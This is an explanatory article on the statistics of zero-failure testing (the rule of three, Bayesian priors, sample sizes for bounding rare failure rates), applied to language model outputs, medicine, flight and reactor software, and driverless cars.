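# Sample sizes and costs of detecting AI failures that occur at very low rates

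## What a test with no failures shows

Zero-failure testing is a method in reliability statistics for judging how often a system fails when a set of trials produced no failures. Engineers apply it to flight software and reactor controls, doctors to new drugs and operations, and AI developers to language models and driverless cars. A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost never appear in a test of a thousand, but a service that handles a million requests a day will have one about once a day. A test with no failures is some evidence that failures are rare, and testers can use the method to calculate how strong that evidence is and how many trials a stronger claim would need.

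Suppose a company checks 1,000 outputs of a language model before release and finds no failures. If the model's failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 23,000, so the company can safely dismiss a rate that high. The chance would be 37% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 90% at 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% at 1 in a million. Because the last two chances are so close, the test is almost useless for telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in a million.

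A trial is a single use of the system: one output, one mile, one hour or one task. The failure rate, written p, is the probability that a trial ends in the failure being tested for. The test distribution is the mix of inputs or conditions from which testers draw their trials, and it may differ from the mix the system meets in use. An upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the test result does not reject at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. For a test with no failures, the 95% bound is the failure rate at which the test would have had a 5% chance of producing that result.

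### The rule of three

If a trial fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. When the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is the product of n such factors, (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. So one can start from p = 0 and raise it until the chance of a clean run has dropped to 5%, and the value of p at that point is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

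Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 2.996. Rounding up to 3 gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failure.

For the company with 1,000 clean outputs, the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact equation gives 0.299%. The company cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, that about 3 in every 1,000 outputs are bad. At a million requests a day, that would be about 3,000 bad outputs.

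Solving the same equation for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number. The 0.05 becomes 0.10 for 90% confidence or 0.01 for 99%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 90% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
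| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| Approximation | 2.3/p | 3/p | 4.6/p |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials needed. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate to be ruled out multiplies that number by ten, and no acceptable confidence level is low enough to offset the increase.

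The rule became widely known through medicine. T. A. Louis published confidence intervals for a count of zero in 1981, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats these examples.

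Clopper and Pearson worked out exact limits for a proportion in 1934. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that the rule of three rests on the one-sided form of those limits and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. (Frequentist methods define probability through repetition of an experiment.) A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but after a test with no failures the lower end can only be zero. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, point out that the interval is then wider than its label implies. Its upper end is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three, so two analysts using textbook methods on the same data can report bounds that differ by almost a quarter.

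In the early 1990s, surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations were claiming series with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the 3/n rule to well-known published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gall bladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole removal of the appendix "the method of choice" on the basis of single studies like these.

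A 12% risk of death or limb loss from a punctured vessel was hardly plausible. The bound is that high because 25 patients are too few to rule out smaller risks, and Eypasch and colleagues note that a higher bound from a smaller series does not mean a more dangerous operation. They also checked the rule of three in small samples and found that with 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact calculation gives 14%. Because the rule always slightly overstates the bound, the usual advice to use it only for n above 30 is more about keeping the estimate accurate than about avoiding understating the risk.

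### Four aims and the samples they take

How large a test should be depends on which of four aims it has, and the largest size needed is more than a hundred times the smallest. The figures here all assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The aim that takes the fewest trials is to see the failure happen at least once, so that somebody can study it and perhaps fix it. If the failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 trials on average, 693 trials give an even chance of seeing it, 1,000 give a 63% chance, and 2,995 give a 95% chance. Testers with this aim can pick the inputs most likely to cause the failure, because they make no claim about how often it occurs.

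Bounding the rate below 1 in 1,000 takes the same 2,995 trials, but all of them must be free of failures and the inputs must be representative. Many systems that meet this requirement will still not pass, which the table above does not show. By design, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 passes only 5% of the time. A system that fails once in 3,000, three times better than the requirement, passes only 37% of the time, and one that is ten times better passes 74% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the true failure rate has to be about a sixtieth of the bound. A zero-failure test therefore suits a team that expects its system to be much better than required. Other teams need a larger test that allows a few failures.

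Estimating the rate takes far more trials than bounding it. When testers count k failures, chance alone scatters the count by about √k, so the 95% margin of error as a share of the estimate is 1.96/√k. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 failures. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, collecting that many takes about 96,000 trials, 32 times as many as the bound required. At 1 in a million, it takes 96 million. *First time seeing a rare event*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that the interval from 0 to 3/N after N clean trials is exceptionally narrow, since with a mix of successes and failures the width shrinks only with the square root of N. The interval is narrow in absolute terms, but the rate could still be half the bound or a thousandth of it, and for rare and serious failures that ratio is usually what matters.

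The last aim is to show that one system is better than another. Testers then have to consider statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose an old model fails once in 1,000 outputs and a new one fails half as often. By the standard normal approximation, 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about 47,000 trials of each model. If the new model fails only 10% less often, it requires about 1.5 million trials of each.

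Hospitals often face this problem with far fewer cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a hospital that had two complications in 500 feeding tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital then had a radiologist check an X-ray before each tube was used, and the next 125 insertions had no complications. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, six times the old rate, so on that basis the hospital cannot claim any improvement. Quigley and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They propose using a best estimate of 2/(5n) instead, which gives 0.32%, and they take this as a sign that the new procedure reduced the risk.

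That conclusion is premature. If the radiologist's check had changed nothing, 125 insertions in a row would still have gone well about 61% of the time. The proposed estimate drops below the old rate after only 100 clean insertions, and an unchanged procedure would reach that number two times in three. Quigley and colleagues are right that decision makers need a best guess as well as a worst case, but a best guess that falls below the old rate after so short a run is weak evidence for paying a radiologist. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 0.4% would have taken about 750 clean insertions.

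### When one or two failures appear

If the company's reviewers had found one bad output among the 1,000, the observed rate would have risen from zero to 1 in 1,000. The bound would also have risen, though by a smaller proportion. The new bound is the failure rate at which a result this good or better, meaning no failures or one, has a 5% chance. If m is the expected number of failures, n × p, then for rare failures the chance of none is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. Setting e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = 0.05 gives m = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. With two failures, m²/2 is added inside the bracket and the bound becomes 6.3/n. *Statistics* (2026), a chapter in the Particle Data Group's review of particle physics, gives the general formula for any number of events.

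For 1,000 outputs, the upper bound therefore rises from 0.30% with no failures to 0.47% with one and 0.63% with two. Cook's post uses a Bayesian calculation with a two-sided interval and gets almost the same upper limit for one failure, 4.7/N, along with a lower limit of 0.1/N. The lower limit is the main new information from a first failure. Testers now know that the failure can happen and that it probably isn't a hundred times rarer than in their sample.

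A tester who sees a failure can still support a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence by running more trials, about 4,740 in total with one failure or 6,300 with two. These totals are valid if the tester fixed the larger number in advance. They are not quite valid if the tester would have stopped and declared success after 2,995 clean trials, and extended the test only because of a failure. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has a 5% chance of passing at the first stopping point and a further 2.6% chance at the second, so the claimed 95% confidence is really about 92%. The loss of confidence is small, but it grows with every further extension.

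### What 95% confidence does not mean

The rule of three comes from assuming a failure rate and calculating how likely a test with no failures would be at that rate. It therefore doesn't give a 95% probability that the true failure rate is below 3/n. *Statistics* explains that the 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if somebody repeated the experiment many times, and that it has no meaning for one fixed interval.

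Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate models fail once in every 100 outputs and the other ten hardly ever fail. A model passes the test if it produces 299 outputs with no failures. All or nearly all of the ten good models pass, and so do four or five of the 90 bad ones, because each bad model has a 5% chance of passing. Nearly a third of the models that pass therefore have the failure rate that the test was meant to exclude. That share depends on how many of the candidates were bad to begin with, which the rule of three does not include.

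The blog post *The Rule of Three and Confidence Intervals* describes an attempt to check by simulation whether the rule covers the true value 95% of the time. The attempt stalled because, for any given n, the rule applies to only one result, zero failures. The 95% coverage is a property of a longer procedure that also gives an interval for one failure, two failures, and so on, and the rule is the zero-failure case of that procedure. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, are more critical of analysts who use such a formula only when the count is zero, because the interval is then known before the data come in and its meaning is questionable. Analysts can address this by writing down before the test what they will do if a failure occurs, as the extended test above also required.

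After 1,000 clean outputs, 3 is an upper bound on the average number of failures per 1,000, not on the number in the next 1,000. Tuyl and colleagues found that people had applied it to the next batch as well. The number of failures in that batch also varies by chance, which adds to the uncertainty about the rate. If every failure rate was equally credible before the first batch, the chance of more than three failures in a second batch of the same size is 1 in 16, a little over the 5% that the rule appears to imply. The chance of more than four is 1 in 32, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of events.

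### Prior knowledge and a count of zero

In Bayesian statistics, calculating the probability that the failure rate is below a given figure requires a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses what one believed before the test. Combining the prior with the test result gives the posterior, which expresses what one should believe afterwards. A common prior is the beta distribution, whose parameters a and b work like imaginary earlier data with a failures and b successes. After n trials without a failure, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b + n.

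With a = b = 1, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally credible before the test. After n trials with no failures, the posterior places 95% of its probability below the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.05, which is about 3/(n + 1). This is the rule of three with one extra trial, so anyone who holds this uniform prior can read the rule as giving a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound.

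But hardly anybody holds a uniform prior, because it puts half its weight on failure rates above 50%, which is an odd belief about a drug or a piece of software that somebody considers fit for testing. It is also only one of several priors that statisticians call uninformative, meaning that they are supposed to have little influence on the result. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 0.5, lowers the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.9/n. The bound shrinks towards zero as both parameters do, and Winkler and colleagues conclude that using an uninformative prior does not make the analysis of a zero count objective. The choice of prior would matter much less if about one in five trials had failed, but a test with no failures provides little information to outweigh the prior.

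Single best estimates vary even more. The table shows what different methods make of the same clean test.

| Method | Result after n clean trials | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed proportion | 0 | 0 |
| Quigley and Revie's estimate | 0.4/n | 0.04% |
| Rate at which a clean run has an even chance | 0.7/n | 0.07% |
| Average under a uniform prior | 1/(n + 2) | 0.10% |
| 95% upper figure, Jeffreys prior | 1.9/n | 0.19% |
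| 95% upper figure, uniform prior | 3/(n + 1) | 0.30% |
| Rule of three | 3/n | 0.30% |

According to Quigley and Revie, people who test explosives use the even-chance estimate. Breitung and Maes prefer the average under a uniform prior, which is 1/(n + 2). Their paper was prompted by a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas-pipeline joints "absolute" because none had ever failed. They criticise analysts who pretend that the next trial will fail, which gives 1/(n + 1), because for large n this treats a record with no failures almost like a record with one. The objection seems to apply equally to 1/(n + 2), although the uniform prior does double the estimate once a failure appears.

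Winkler and colleagues prefer that analysts include their prior knowledge in the estimate. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts to it. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. But before seeing any patients, an analyst might have expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old, at 0.15%, and been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits those two judgements and carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the mean estimate is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

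The example shows how strongly a prior can affect a result, and why a regulator might be uneasy. The upper figure of 0.11% is below the old agent's risk, which implies 95% confidence that the new agent is safer, but that confidence comes mostly from the prior. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The prior's average equals the old agent's risk, but it is so skewed that it put the chance of a lower risk at about 89% before the first patient was treated. The 167 patients without a reaction raised this to about 96%. Someone who had agreed to both of the original judgements might well be surprised to learn that they implied so much confidence before any patient was treated.

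Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of one patient to 5,000, while keeping its average at 0.15%. The 95% upper bound never rose above 0.4%. For anyone who accepts that average, the finding of a bound well below 1.8% is therefore robust, but the claim that the new agent is better than the old one is not. Quigley and Revie add that people find it very hard to state beliefs about rare events precisely enough. One response is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors specify only part of a prior and assume the worst about the rest. Assessors have applied it to driverless cars.

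Using the high bound is often safe, but not always. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a case from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000. The probability that she had it depended almost entirely on the test's false-alarm rate, the share of healthy babies it wrongly flags, and there had been no false alarms so far. If that rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. If it was 1 in 13,000, the probability was 4.9%.

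Using the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 as the false-alarm rate lowers the probability that the child is ill to about 2%. The bound is meant to be cautious, but it makes the illness look less likely, so parents who rely on it may worry too little. Winkler and colleagues used a prior based on medical advice and got an average false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability that the child was ill. They generally advise being candid instead of conservative, and using the whole distribution in the next calculation.

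Adding bounds together also gives too high a total, because, as Quigley and colleagues warn, the pessimism compounds. Suppose a system has ten parts, all of which have to work, and each part has passed 1,000 independent trials. Adding the ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3% for the whole system, but a single calculation on all ten failure-free tests gives 0.3%.

### Conditions for the arithmetic

Everything so far assumes that trials are independent, the system stays the same, test inputs resemble those in use, and testers recognise every failure. Real tests routinely violate these assumptions, and the effect is sometimes easy to quantify.

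The bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 outputs come from 100 prompts with ten trivial rewordings each, and the rewordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, the company has run only 100 trials. Its bound is 3%, ten times what it thought. Failures that affect many copies of a deployed system at once are a more severe form of the same problem.

The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. Software teams usually respond to a failure by repairing it, but the clean trials from before the repair were run on a different system. A tester who wants a zero-failure result has to restart the count after the repair. Including the old trials may be reasonable if the repair was small, but that is a judgement about the repair that the formula doesn't account for.

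The match between test and use is probably the condition that fails most often. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of an unusual kind, and that the model gets a tenth of those wrong and handles all the others correctly. Its failure rate in use is 1 in 1,000. If the test set contains none of the unusual requests, a million clean trials will not reveal the problem. The bound is valid for the test distribution but does not apply to the distribution of real requests.

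Testers who know about the unusual requests can test them separately. About 300 trials of those requests without a failure bound their failure rate at 1%. Since they make up 1% of use, this bounds their contribution to the overall failure rate at 1 in 10,000. Getting the same bound from a sample of ordinary use would take 30,000 trials. The smaller sample is enough only if testers know which requests are risky and how common they are, and the other 99% of requests still need their own bound.

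A clean result means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of true failures they recognise, is 50%, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. This correction assumes that the reviewer misses failures at random. A larger sample does not help detect a kind of failure that the reviewer never recognises.

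## Flight and reactor software: one failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has one of the strictest reliability targets in engineering. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a critical system on an airliner to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, trace the figure to an FAA advisory circular and consider it reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years, so a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. An airliner has many critical systems, and if ten of them just meet the target, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises to 63%.

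By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years. The whole fleet in the example flies a thirtieth of those hours before it retires.

Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails on an input will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. It still has a failure rate, because the weather, the pilots and the rest of the aircraft supply its inputs in an unpredictable order, and some inputs trigger faults that were there from the start. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, used this model in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that no feasible amount of testing could show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini came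 to the same conclusion in a paper that year. Both papers examine several ways to avoid such long testing.

### Parallel copies and emulators

The simplest way to speed up testing is to run many copies at once, since 1,000 machines collect 1,000 hours of experience every hour. Butler and Finelli calculated the wait for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA figure. One copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years, and they thought fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that a test could rarely use more than ten.

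Computers have become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that testers can now run very long tests on emulators, programs that imitate the real computer. Collecting 3 billion hours in a year would take about 340,000 emulators running in real time, or 34,000 running ten times faster. That would be expensive but no longer seems absurd.

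Littlewood and Strigini point out that testers have to trust the equipment that runs the tests and the program that judges whether each output is correct. The simulated conditions also have to match real flight. If a simulator never produces a certain combination of icing and sensor faults, testers learn nothing about how the software handles it, even after 3 billion hours without a failure.

### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

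Programs usually improve during testing because programmers repair each fault they find. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the failures so far and extend it to estimate the repaired program's failure rate without a fresh test. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth, and the logarithm of its failure rate fell roughly in a straight line.

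A flight system that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in ten hours. To keep its chance of failing in that time to 10⁻⁹, it can fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault is so rare that testers would wait 340,000 years on average to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testers could stop earlier and trust the line, but they would be assuming that it stays straight over eleven powers of ten in which they have no data.

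Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

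### Versions written by separate teams

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing several copies of a component and taking a vote among their outputs. Copies of one program all contain the same faults, so the equivalent for software is to have separate teams write different versions from the same specification. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input.

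If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the system's failure rate is about 3p² per input. Butler and Finelli take p to be one in a million, which gives 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour at one input a second. This approach is attractive because p is easy to test. Running three million inputs without a failure takes only 35 days at that speed, and the system's failure rate can then be calculated from p. Without independence, however, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

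In the best-known experiment on the subject, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs to test the assumption that the versions fail independently. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers later confirmed the result.

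Separately written versions of a program can fail together because their programmers made similar mistakes, or just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million. But even if they fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 1 in 100 of those, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

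To show that its own versions are an exception, a team would have to measure how often they fail together, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but in their example the true figure is once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the team would probably take this as support for independence.

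Littlewood and Strigini say that separate versions do make a system more reliable, but by much less than the multiplication implies. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) calls claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they are based on complete independence between software systems. It is the report of a study group set up to advise on nuclear safety in Britain.

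### Past products, prior belief and proof

A manufacturer might instead cite its earlier products as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a development method has produced n systems, all of which met the target, and that nothing else is known about the method. The probability that the next system will also meet it is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is about 95% after 20 successes, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on every earlier system having really achieved a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour, and manufacturers seldom have the data to show that for any of them. The new system may also differ from the old ones in some important way, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

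A good record and a failure-free test together give only slightly more confidence than either alone. Someone who starts with no belief about the failure rate and sees 1,000 hours without a failure can expect only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, after testing for only 1,000, must more or less believe in that figure before testing begins.

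A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification avoids statistics. But people and proof-checking software make mistakes, and a proof covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something about the real aircraft. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which this was true.

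### Reactor protection software

Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor is much easier to test. A protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and stops the reactor when they leave the safe range. Engineers measure its reliability per demand, meaning per event that requires a shutdown. Demands are rare in a real plant, but a simulator can produce thousands.

Butler and Finelli's formula shows how much this helps. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is again a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in ten hours, the average testing time before a failure is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because flight control is not among them.

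Reactor software has a more modest target. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Readers have often credited them with proving that 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ is a hard limit, but they denied this in 2011. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

The nuclear regulator required an independent programme of checks on the computer-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station in England. The programme ran 5,000 simulated demands on the system to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, according to *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016). That claim is ten times weaker than the guidelines' limit, and 99% confidence in it requires about 4,600 demands.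 For the reactors at Hinkley Point C, EDF planned to run 50,000 tests on the final software release and use a 99% confidence level, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If all the tests succeed, they support a bound of just under one failure in 10,000 demands.

Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, lists the usual conditions for such tests: a realistic mix of demands, independent tests and a checker that detects every failure. Protection systems meet the last two unusually well. Operators reset the system after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, which helps keep the tests independent. Failures are easy to detect because the correct response to a simulated accident is nearly always to stop the reactor.

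Matching the mix of demands is harder, because the plant may meet some kinds of accident more often than its designers expected. In an example from Bishop and Povyakalo, 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five kinds of demand bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rarest kind makes up 0.2% of expected demands and so gets only six tests. If it turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of that one kind beforehand lowers the worst bound for an error of this size to 2.2 in 1,000. Adding 300 tests of every kind keeps the original bound but makes the programme 50% longer.

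A claim of 1 in 1,000 was far from enough for the plant. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for Sizewell B's protection as a whole as one failure in 10 million demands, and for the later UK EPR design as one in a billion. Other equipment has to make up the difference. Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, describes a second protection system at Sizewell B that contains no computers and covers the more likely faults, while the computer-based system covers all of them. If the software fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the second system may fail on only 1 in 10,000 if the two together are to meet the 1 in 10 million requirement. Multiplying the two rates again assumes that the failures are independent. This is easier to defend here than for two programs, because a system without software cannot contain the same programming error, but both designs could still be based on the same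 misunderstanding of the reactor.

### What regulators accept instead

The FAA's 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason from DO-178, the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software. Its drafters looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors and found none they could trust enough, so they set no numerical requirement and asked developers for good practice and thorough documentation. Littlewood and Strigini read this as an admission that regulators require a very low failure rate and then accept "some other, insufficient method of certification".

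Manufacturers add redundancy. On the 777, Boeing used several different components with a vote between them wherever it could not see and control how a part was made. This included compilers, which translate source code into machine code. Boeing chose components built with different technologies, employed people with different training, and watched for errors that the components had in common. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend making the system easier to analyse by using few interacting components whose failures engineers can model simply.

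British nuclear regulators expect evidence about the development process and independent checks, which include statistical testing. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report for the UK EPR, follows this approach and also describes a backup system without computers. Such a backup reduces how reliable the software has to be. When a critic of Sizewell B questioned whether anybody could rely on 100,000 lines of code, a manager at the operator, Nuclear Electric, told The Independent that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

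The main objection to process evidence is that nobody knows what failure rate it implies. The US National Academies warn that an organisation with an excellent process can still produce badly flawed software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends stricter practices for more critical systems. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still could not agree what reliability they could claim for a system built to it. Nobody kept count, either, of how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, accepts that measuring reliability will not be practical for every system, but warns that where it is practical, developers who merely follow a standard may miss ways to reduce risk.

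Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good practice as evidence that the software has no faults at all, instead of as evidence for a particular failure rate. Supporting the aviation target this way would require very high confidence that the software is fault-free. Suppose that 99 out of 100 programs developed by a strict method have no dangerous faults, and the other fails once in a million hours. The average failure rate is then 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 999 fault-free programs out of 1,000, and nobody has records that could establish such a proportion.

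Certified systems have worked, as defenders of current practice can point out. After visiting Boeing and the FAA, among others, Littlewood and colleagues agreed in 1998 that computers in safety-critical roles had been successful, but thought the operating experience was far too short to show that any of the systems was free of potentially catastrophic design faults. If all 1,000 aircraft in the earlier fleet complete their 30 years without a catastrophic software failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, thirty times the target. Records from other aircraft types add hours, but mostly with different software.

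The record is more useful for short forecasts. Someone who started with no belief about the failure rate and has seen 100 million hours without a failure should expect about a 1% chance of one in the next million, by the same calculation that gave even odds for the next 1,000 hours. That is a good reason to keep flying an established aircraft. A new type has no such record when regulators decide whether to certify it. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set a less strict requirement for its first years in service, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

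## The road miles needed to show that driverless cars are safe

Driverless cars have an easier target than airliners if they only have to match human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the aviation target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match human drivers, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

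Google's test fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and had 11 crashes, none fatal. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. Human drivers would have had a 98.6% chance of covering that distance without a death.

### Three questions about deaths

Kalra and Paddock begin with the least demanding claim, that the cars' death rate is no higher than the human one. If no one dies during the test, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is

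n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

To convert miles into years, they imagine a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any test fleet they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to reach 275 million. Even if its death rate were half that of human drivers, it would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

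The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles, or about three years of driving, would be enough. However, a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

Their next question is how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20%. As with any rare failure, that margin requires about 96 events. If the true rate equals the human one, collecting 96 deaths takes

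n = (1.96 / 0.2)² / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles,

which would take the 100 cars about 400 years.

Finally, they ask how many miles would show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' true rate. For 95% confidence and 80% statistical power, the standard approximation is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

If the cars' death rate is 20% lower than human drivers', at 0.872 per 100 million miles, showing this would take 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years of driving. Over that distance the cars would cause about 99 deaths on average, and human drivers about 124. The RAND report also gives 5 billion miles for the same comparison, but a test of that length would miss a real 20% improvement half the time. An improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles to show, or nearly 10,000 years of driving.

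The formula is unreliable when driverless cars are much safer than human drivers. It uses a normal approximation that, according to Kalra and Paddock, requires more than 30 expected failures, and the expected number drops below 30 once the cars are about a third safer. For cars that are 90% safer, the formula gives 70 million miles. That is too low, because showing that cars are at least as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles even if nobody dies. An exact calculation for a test that allows one death gives about 435 million miles, or 20 years, and cars that are 90% safer would have a 92% chance of passing.

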